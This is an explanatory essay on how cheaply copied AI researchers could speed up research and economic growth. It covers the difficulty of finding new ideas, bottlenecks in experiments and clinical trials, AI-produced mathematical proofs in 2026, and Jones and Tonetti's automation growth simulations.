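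Even a β estimated correctly from past research might not apply to copied researchers. Clancy lists several ways institutions, rather than nature, could have made research less productive: companies have withdrawn from basic science, scientists are older on average, and careers depend increasingly on citations. Copies would not age, and nobody would need to judge them by their citations. If such problems explain much of the decline in research productivity, copies would face a lower β than the historical one, though nobody has worked out how much lower.

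### Patents and the case against harder ideas

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue that growth has weakened for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. They measured ideas by counting patents rather than inferring them from growth. They linked patent records to data on all American firms over 45 years, then studied the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth.

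On average, firms produce more patents per unit of research than they used to, and a given percentage increase in research brings at least as large an increase in patents as before. Firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. However, the growth in output per worker that patents don't account for has declined.

According to an article in Asterisk magazine about an earlier version of the paper, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies so much that the rise may not be real. A fall as large as Bloom and colleagues' results would suggest is much harder to reconcile with the data.

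To check whether more patents just meant more trivial ones, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The top 5% on this measure include the telephone and the typewriter. Firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per dollar of research as in 1977. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

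The wording of a patent shows whether others later worked on similar things, but it doesn't measure how much the invention raised output. Changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research, and firms keep some inventions secret. The stock market values the average patent less than it once did, which could mean that inventions have become less useful or that firms have become worse at profiting from them.

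Measures of scientific ideas look less encouraging. Clancy reports that papers per author held steady for most of the twentieth century and have since risen slightly, but that the papers may contribute less. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in science went to work from the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Since 2005, the variety of phrases in the titles of a fixed number of papers has fallen, a sign that more scientists are working on the same ideas.

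β can also be high when patents per researcher stay constant. Suppose a fixed team obtains ten patents a year. A year's work increases its stock of patents by 10% when it has 100, but by only 1% when it has 1,000. If productivity growth depends on the percentage growth of that stock, the team contributes less to growth over time even though it invents as much as ever. For example, if doubling the stock raises productivity by 26%, constant patents per researcher imply β = 3.

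Fort and colleagues have good evidence that inventors are not running out of things to invent, but weaker evidence that ideas are not getting harder to find in the sense that matters for the ideas production function. Their finding that other sources of growth have declined lowers the estimate of β, but probably not by much. If obstacles unrelated to research had reduced US productivity growth by half a percentage point every year since 1948, ideas would have contributed 1.9% a year instead of 1.4%, and β/λ would fall from 3.7 to 2.7. For β/λ to fall to 1, ideas would have had to contribute more than 5% a year.

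If Fort and colleagues are right, the slow spread of ideas between firms may be one reason growth has weakened, and many copied researchers would produce plenty of inventions but raise output only as far as firms adopted them. Bloom and colleagues measured progress for the whole economy by productivity, so their β already includes whatever obstacles kept past inventions from raising output. β could therefore overstate how hard invention is and still be about right for predicting growth, if those obstacles stay the same.

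### Overlap among simultaneous researchers

The value of λ depends on how often people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising projects and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers would cover between nine and ten projects, and 100 would cover about 63. A thousand would cover nearly all of them, so the last 900 researchers would add only about 37 projects. The implied λ is about 0.8 for the first tenfold increase and 0.2 for the second.

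This exaggerates the waste, since a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, and finished projects can lead to new ones. Bloom and colleagues argue that doubling research within a year would cause much more duplication than doubling it gradually. Copying could increase research suddenly, so the short-run λ may matter more for copies than it has for people.

Nobody knows the right value of λ. Bloom and colleagues used 1, partly because economists have not agreed on another value, and checked that their main results also hold at 0.75. A review cited by Erdil and colleagues looked at many earlier estimates and found that the returns to extra research effort diminish fairly strongly. But Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers can learn from one another.

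Uncertainty about λ for human researchers matters less for long-run forecasts than it seems to, because the historical data mainly determine the ratio β/λ. If λ is 0.5, the same data imply a β of about 1.55 instead of 3.1, and ten times as many researchers still eventually make technology about 2.1 times as good. The improvement takes longer, because growth initially rises about threefold instead of tenfold. Overlap would reduce the long-run gain from copying only if copies' work overlapped more than human researchers' work has.

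New ideas might become too hard to find, because copies of one person would have the same education, favourite methods and blind spots. If there were a hundred possible projects and every copy considered the same one the most promising, a thousand copies would cover only that project. AI systems that learned from the same data could have this problem even if different companies trained them.

But copies could also coordinate in ways that people can't. A hundred copies with a shared memory could divide up the hundred projects and cover them all, while a hundred people choosing at random would miss about 37. Copies could also tell one another about failed experiments, which human scientists often don't publish. Much human duplication comes from secrecy between competitors. Copies working for one organisation would have no reason to keep secrets from each other, though copies owned by rival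 companies would. Expanding the workforce with copies also would not lower its average ability.

Evidence on whether AI narrows research comes mostly from studies of scientists who use it as a tool. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews several of these studies. The largest, by Hao and colleagues, covers papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. One explanation is that scientists choose topics with plenty of data because AI works best on them. The narrowing is small, and two papers on the same topic need not duplicate each other. The difference in output may also overstate the effect of AI, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

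A study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, found the opposite effect. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. AI therefore seems to narrow research when it rewards people for working where data are abundant, and to widen it when it supplies missing data. Neither study tested whether AI systems that choose their own projects would choose different ones.

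Competition could cause crowding even among researchers with varied ideas. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, companies invent by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but leads to larger advances, and AI helps most with these combinations. At first, automating more research tasks encourages companies to attempt them. But AI also helps their competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, once automation passes a certain level, companies return to safer, smaller improvements. This result is theoretical and depends on researchers working for profit. A government or foundation that paid for copies could tell them to attempt the riskier combinations.

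### What more researchers would achieve

The table shows how many times better technology would eventually be than it otherwise would have been if society multiplied its number of researchers once. The lowest β is close to the estimates for software and to Ekerdt and Wu's estimate for the whole economy, which corrects for the falling ability of researchers. The middle β is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the economy, and the highest is about one standard error above Erdil and colleagues' ratio. The columns with λ = 0.5 apply if the copies' work overlaps much more than human researchers' work has.

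| β | Tenfold increase, λ = 1 | Thousandfold increase, λ = 1 | Tenfold increase, λ = 0.5 | Thousandfold increase, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 3.1 (middle) | 2.1 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 (high) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With λ = 1, a thousandfold increase achieves less at the high β than a tenfold increase does at the low one. Even so, a β of 5 would not stop growth from accelerating if copies could do every kind of work and fixed inputs accounted for only a tenth of production. With λ = 0.5, a β of 5 would be exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

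## What research needs besides researchers

Cheap copying supplies researchers but not the laboratories, instruments and test animals they need. If everything else stays the same, effective research effort (R) rises by less than the number of copies. How much less depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of these other inputs.

### Unlimited thinking, limited experiments

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1 and thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory will use about 10% more thinking per experiment. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, because extra thinking is a poor replacement for experiments.

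Suppose thinking (T) and experiments (E) matter equally, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. Its research effort is

R = √(T × E) if σ = 1

R = 2 ÷ (1/T + 1/E) if σ = 0.5

The table shows what happens to R if thinking increases while E stays at 1.

| Thinking | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | Just under 2 |
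| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

At σ = 0.5, the laboratory is like a team whose projects take six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Even instant thinking would only cut each project from a year to six months, so faster thinking could at most double the number of projects the team finishes. Experiments would be the weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits the whole process.

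With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a million times as many researchers would eventually make technology about 86 times as good if their equipment multiplied too. If experiments stayed at today's level, technology would become about 9.3 times as good at σ = 1, and only 25% better at σ = 0.5.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025) extended this reasoning from two inputs to many in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not Charles Jones, the economist who developed semi-endogenous growth theory.) In the 2025 model, research consists of tasks such as framing a question, collecting and analysing data, and writing up the results. People can do all the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

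The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them per dollar, and σ. Most of the worked examples use the equivalent of σ = 0.5.

About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other OECD countries goes on labour. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and people kept doing the rest, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. The same staff would produce 1.5 times as much because machines would no longer slow them down. Laboratories could also spend the machines' third of the budget on more staff, which would multiply output by 1.5 again.

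Even this is too generous to AI, because software can't replace a telescope or a building. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. In general, at σ = 0.5, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/c²

where c is the share of the budget that now goes on tasks AI cannot do. For other values of σ below 1, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2.

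AI can also take over tasks from people. The next table applies Jones's formula to a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, which already do half of all tasks. It gives the speed of progress as a multiple of today's.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Machines ten times as good | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
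| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | Unlimited |

To make progress ten times as fast, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of people's tasks, even if they were infinitely good at them. If machines were ten times as good as they are now, they would have to take over about four fifths. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

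The largest figures in the table hold only if money can speed up the remaining work. When infinitely good machines take over 90% of people's tasks, the remaining tasks account for a fifteenth of the old budget. Removing every other obstacle makes progress 15 times as fast, and putting 15 times as many people on the remaining tasks multiplies that by 15 again, to 225 times. But if one of those tasks is waiting for cells to grow, hiring more people won't shorten it, and the gain could be 15 times or less.

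The evidence for σ = 0.5 is indirect. In an earlier study, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated a similar model for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the median field. But they looked at how teammates' abilities combine, and machines might combine with people differently.

Jones also points out that in a minute a computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if inverting matrices had been 1% of the work, speeding it up a billionfold would have made research only 23% faster even at σ = 1.

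A better reason to expect a low σ is that one mistake can ruin a whole project. If a project has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the project without error only 36% of the time. The system would be much less useful than its average score suggests, unless it or someone else could find and correct the errors.

### Time, equipment and data

Cells and bacteria take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments often take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. If a discovery requires 20 rounds of three-month experiments, each designed using the results of the last, it takes at least five years, however many copies work on it. But a society with enough laboratories could pursue a thousand such discoveries at once. Slow experiments therefore delay progress but do not necessarily limit how much is eventually made. They would slow the feedback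 loop from research to output and back, because income from a discovery cannot fund more researchers until the discovery has been made.

Equipment is easier to increase than some other research inputs because it can be bought. A laboratory with too few microscopes for its copied researchers can order more, and the copies could help design cheaper ones. Large instruments such as particle accelerators, however, can take years to build. Computing costs matter even in research that needs no laboratory, particularly when AI systems run experiments on other AI systems.

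Data can be scarce even when they seem plentiful. Amodei used to measure the proteins in biological samples, and complains that such data are noisy and often don't show which cells the proteins came from, or where in the cell they were. Better analysis could recover some of what the noise hides, but if the instrument never recorded a fact, somebody would have to build a better instrument and repeat the measurement.

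### Clinical trials and approval

Medical researchers also have to show that treatments work in people. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to tell whether it does more good than harm.

Clinical trials could be much smaller if copied researchers found more effective drugs. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect measured in standard deviations. A trial of a drug with an effect of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug with an effect of 0.8 needs about 25.

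Greater effectiveness does less to speed up safety testing. Researchers must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. A small trial also cannot quickly show that a drug prevents a disease that takes 20 years to develop, unless researchers have found an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

Some delays are administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The American drug regulator held its advisory meeting almost a month after Pfizer announced the final trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice for such meetings. Researchers cannot remove such delays by thinking harder, but governments could do so without any new science.

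### Choosing questions and checking answers

When testing is scarce, choosing what to test matters more. A laboratory that receives a million proposals but can test only a thousand needs a way to pick good ones. Copied researchers could do this if they had good judgement about which problems were important and solvable. But greater scientific skill can't settle people's disagreements about which diseases deserve the most money.

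Research also needs more testing as ideas become easier to produce. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 explanations for a disease, of which ten are correct. A quick test that passes 90% of correct explanations and 5% of incorrect ones will pass nine correct explanations and about 50 incorrect ones. The laboratory will then need slower experiments to tell them apart. A better AI system helps most by making fewer bad proposals, since more proposals of the same quality would only lengthen the queue for these experiments.

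### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* accepts most of these limits but still predicts very large gains. Economists study the marginal returns to labour or capital, which are the extra output from one more unit of either. Amodei proposed studying intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He expected other inputs to limit what intelligence could achieve at first, but he thought intelligence would be used to get around many of those limits over time.

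He predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He argued that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

One of Amodei's reasons is that a few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Another is that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also observes that many successful projects were small and unfashionable, and that most major discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them simultaneously.

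These reasons support high returns to intelligence in biology, but hardly establish a factor of ten. Scientists who have made one great discovery attract better students and more money, which would help them make another. Hindsight also makes the use of CRISPR look more obvious than it was. Biologists knew of many other curiosities in bacteria that never proved useful, and they needed experiments as well as insight to find out what CRISPR does.

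Amodei was very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, but open to the idea that it could achieve a thousand years of progress in ten. Both average 100 years of progress a year, but the longer period leaves time for experiments that have to follow one another, so he did not expect that rate from the start.

He thought that a drug that works well could go from start to finish in about a year, and cited the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which received approval in nine months. The vaccines are a favourable example because infections were so common that trials could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months, and because governments gave the work extraordinary priority.

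Amodei's prediction is compatible with Jones's model. In the model, a tenfold acceleration requires machines ten times as good as today's to do about 80% of people's tasks, and Amodei's virtual biologist would do or direct nearly all of them. Jones expects such AI to produce less than a tenfold acceleration if people must keep more than about half of their tasks. Amodei and Jones disagree mainly about how much of biology AI could take over and how far it could shorten the rest.

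### Better experiments, and more of them

Good researchers learn more from each experiment, and treating experiments as a fixed input leaves this out. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a test takes a week. A laboratory that tests the compounds one at a time in random order will need about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer chemist would mix the compounds into ten batches, putting each compound into a different combination of batches, and test all ten at once. The pattern of positive results would identify the compound in a week, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

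Ten tests with the clever design achieve as much as 500 with the other. If every experiment could be improved that much, the ceiling on research effort at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 100, but there would still be a ceiling. Without knowing more about the compounds beforehand, no one could reliably find the right one with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. The method also fails if compounds interfere with one another, and most biological questions are messier than this one.

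Better prediction can reduce testing too. If AI correctly narrowed the 1,000 compounds to ten, a laboratory would need five or six individual tests on average. Amodei suggests that AI could eventually develop cell experiments, animal models or simulations that predict much better what a drug will do in people. Researchers would have to check those predictions against results from patients before trusting them, so trials would become unnecessary only gradually.

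If researchers could be copied cheaply, it would also be worthwhile to build more laboratories. In the two-input example with σ = 0.5, an extra experiment adds four times as much research effort when thinking is unlimited as when thinking and experiments are equally scarce. Companies might then compete for animal facilities and automated laboratories instead of chemists.

This adjustment could be slow. Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, two of the economists who modelled abundant AI geniuses, discuss it in an essay summarised by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger. They expect much of the new problem-solving capacity to sit idle if it arrives before organisations can test its proposals. They also expect companies to experiment less than would be best for society, partly because companies may keep what they learn to themselves. They recommend policies that encourage experiments and the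 sharing of results. Their argument is mostly about businesses trying out AI, but science could face the same shortage of testing capacity.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs almost nothing besides thinking, computers and a way to check the results. Jones predicted that superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a similar difference. Mathematics provided a first test of these predictions in 2026.

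Much of the work used Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had to turn a known argument into a form that a computer could check.

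The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, was a larger job. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

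AI also found new results. OpenAI released 377 in October, most from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how the primes are distributed. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

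Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude for months. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), he says he pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of steps. An expert still contributed to this proof, whereas most of OpenAI's results needed much less guidance. Etingof and Gerovitch say in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

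Checking the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A laboratory has no comparably quick and reliable way to test whether a new theory of Alzheimer's disease is true.

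However, people's attention was scarcer than computing time. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had described the necessary checks eight days before Alpöge's announcement and noted that nobody had yet run them on many of OpenAI's results. Dozens of volunteers will help check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a few hundred less famous theorems have to wait to be checked.

When AI translates a proof from English into code, Lean also cannot check whether the English version is correct. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying a result OpenAI announced about the equations of fluid flow did not match the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing only the code.

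### What became scarce once proofs were cheap

Nobody yet understands the whole Riemann proof. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person 20 years to read at 50 pages per working day. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a panel where the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster argued that mathematics has to involve human understanding to be important.

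Etingof and Gerovitch likewise want their profession to stop competing to produce theorems and start valuing understanding, judgement and communication. They propose that universities rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring, since a paper no longer shows much about its author's ability.

Human understanding limits further progress only if people have to take the next step. An AI system can use a proved theorem in its next proof even if no human has read the earlier proof. If AI continues to choose problems, prove theorems and build on them, mathematical knowledge could grow very quickly while human understanding falls further behind. But people would still need usable explanations to apply results or decide which ones deserve attention, and AI may be able to write those too.

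AI already helps people check proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a separate 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had told him about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

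The number of people willing to do the scarce work could fall, though. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% said more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research.

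Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its results on 6 October. They volunteered for the survey, so they may not represent young mathematicians in general, and those who reported a lower chance of staying had not necessarily decided to leave. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so.

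Some respondents had also stopped discussing unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who learned about a problem their group was studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. Such secrecy could waste some of the gains from AI on duplicated work.

The events of 2026 support the prediction that research speeds up dramatically when AI can do nearly all of it. They don't show how much faster mathematics is advancing overall, since 377 theorems could matter more or less than one good new idea. Translating known proofs into Lean also suits AI particularly well, because the agents are given the statement to prove and can immediately check whether they have succeeded.

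### Laboratory science

Developing a drug involves many steps that computers cannot finish alone. To design a treatment for a cancer, researchers may look for the mutation that drives it, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and find a compound that blocks the protein's effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold greatly improved the step of working out the protein's structure. If that step had accounted for 5% of the cost of drug development, making the step free and instant would have sped up drug development by about 11% at σ = 0.5.

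Amodei sees AlphaFold as evidence that AI can solve problems that people had failed to solve in decades of careful work, while Jones sees it as evidence that solving one problem doesn't greatly accelerate a field. Both are right about AlphaFold, but it does only one task, so its modest effect on drug development doesn't show what an AI system could achieve if it did most of the other tasks as well.

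Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers have transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research. New tools can create new human tasks, such as designing experiments that nobody could have analysed before. A copied physicist could do these tasks too, but would still need an accelerator.

In drug discovery, the benefits of AI have depended on human expertise. Bazzichi and colleagues review studies from 2021 and 2024 which found that AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in companies that know the field well enough to recognise false positives. Those studies predate today's models, which may be better at rejecting their own bad ideas. But even a model that makes few mistakes needs experiments when existing knowledge can't distinguish a good compound from a bad one.

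The number of papers scientists publish is a poor measure of how much AI has helped laboratories. AI can speed up analysis and writing without speeding up experiments, so a scientist might publish three papers from data that once produced one. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, but this is weak evidence that laboratories are making discoveries three times as fast.

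The possible gain in medicine depends heavily on how long trials take. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six years to test. If AI made the design instant and changed nothing else, the drug would arrive in six years, or 1.7 times as fast. If better drugs and better planning also halved the testing time, it would arrive in three years, or 3.3 times as fast. To reach Amodei's figure of about one year, testing would have to fall from six years to one, even with instant design.

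## How the rest of the economy limits the gains

Discoveries raise output only when somebody uses them. A new catalyst has no economic effect until a chemical plant installs it, and even free chemicals would not help a nursery school look after more children. Copied researchers could therefore make discoveries quickly while most of the economy kept growing slowly.

Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not move growth in American income per person away from 2% a year for long. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that each of these technologies may have kept growth from slowing as older ones ran out of easy improvements. AI might likewise only keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. But Jones also thinks growth could accelerate if machines learn to do every task a person can do.

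### An economy made of essential tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a long list of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. In a Stanford business school podcast (McDowell, 2026), Jones gave the example of car makers, who use robots on their assembly lines but still need people to thread wiring through the body. A company that could paint cars for nothing would not sell many more of them if the wiring took as long as before.

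The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is therefore below 1, as it probably is between thinking and experiments in a laboratory. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, whose numbers they say may change. They chose it partly because a review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. Some recent estimates are higher, between 0.4 and 0.7, but all these estimates should overstate σ because they include firms' ability to shift tasks from people to machines.

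Spending on computers also suggests a low σ. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since fallen to about 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on it.

When a machine first becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, the machine costs about half as much as the worker after 20 years.

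Most productivity growth since 1950 depended on giving machines more tasks. If machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on answers from ChatGPT. They asked it to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain very little.

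### What perfect machines would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If X is the output of those tasks and Z is the output of all the others, total output Y is given by

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a · X^((σ−1)/σ) + b · Z^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b measure how important each group of tasks is. Because σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the first term on the right shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. Before the change, this term made up a share s of the total. In a competitive economy, s is also the share of income that goes to those tasks. Removing the term leaves 1 − s of the original total, and taking the root gives

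new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%, and with σ = 0.3 by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider work that people could do remotely on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and they suppose half of it pays for such work, so s is one third. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of this work would raise output by about 19% (they print 18%).

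The table shows how many times larger output would become for other values.

| Share of income going to the perfected tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

The column for σ = 0.2 matters because Jones seems to have moved towards that value. The blog Conversable Economist reports that his summer 2026 essay gives a 19% gain from replacing half of all inputs, the same as the formula's result at σ = 0.2.

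The figure for software covers only the tasks that software already does, so it is less surprising than it sounds. If AI writes new software that does an accountant's job, machines do a larger share of tasks, and most past growth came from increases in that share.

The formula also assumes that the people who used to do the perfected tasks do nothing useful afterwards. If all the office workers instead moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double, and output would rise by about 48% rather than 19%. Few accountants could become good electricians quickly, so the gain would probably start near 19% and rise as people retrained.

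### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to see how growth might change over time. Society spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a great deal and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated (β = 3, with λ = 1). People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

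In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so the model, like Davidson's, must fail before then. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, already about twice the long-run American rate.

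Jones and Tonetti's results changed between drafts. In the January version, people are 19% richer by 2060 in the first simulation. In slides from May, they are 15% richer, and growth in the second simulation reaches 13% by 2040 instead of 9.6%. These changes are small compared with the difference between the two simulations, which Jones and Tonetti regard as extremes.

Even the slow simulation leads to very fast growth eventually. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ (phi). Each 1% rise in total output pays for enough research and equipment to raise output per person by Φ% in the long run. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and growth settles at

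long-run growth of income per person = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. In the first simulation, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives 19% a year, though the economy takes well over a century to get anywhere near that rate. In the second, Φ is about 2, and growth accelerates without limit.

Because Φ is so close to 1, the long-run forecast is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8, with the other numbers unchanged, would push Φ above 1, and no estimate of β is nearly that precise. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive, because growth rises slowly whether Φ is 0.95 or 1.02.

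### Why the last tasks decide the outcome

As machines improve, the things they make get cheaper, and a growing share of spending would go to whatever people still do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that live music gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods because a string quartet still needs four players. Automation counteracts this effect by moving tasks from people to machines.

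Under the formula with σ = 0.3, perfecting tasks that account for 90% of income makes output 2.7 times as large. Perfecting tasks that account for only another 9% of the original income multiplies output by 2.7 again. Each further tenfold cut in the share left to humans has the same effect, and output is unlimited only when that share reaches zero.

Jones and Tonetti therefore ran each simulation under three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes. In the first, machines eventually do every task, so society can multiply its entire workforce by building more machines, and growth explodes. In the second, about 3% of tasks always need people. Machines become so productive that their tasks cost almost nothing, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people become more productive. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching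 it, and growth can either explode or slow down, depending on Φ.

In the slow simulation, the three versions look the same for 75 years, so policymakers could not tell from growth statistics which path the economy was on until long after they needed to know.

Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that may need people for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Some of these could limit the economy more than others. If nobody could automate football, people would pay more to watch it, but factories could still multiply. If nobody could automate electrical work, that could limit how quickly new factories are built, because they need wiring.

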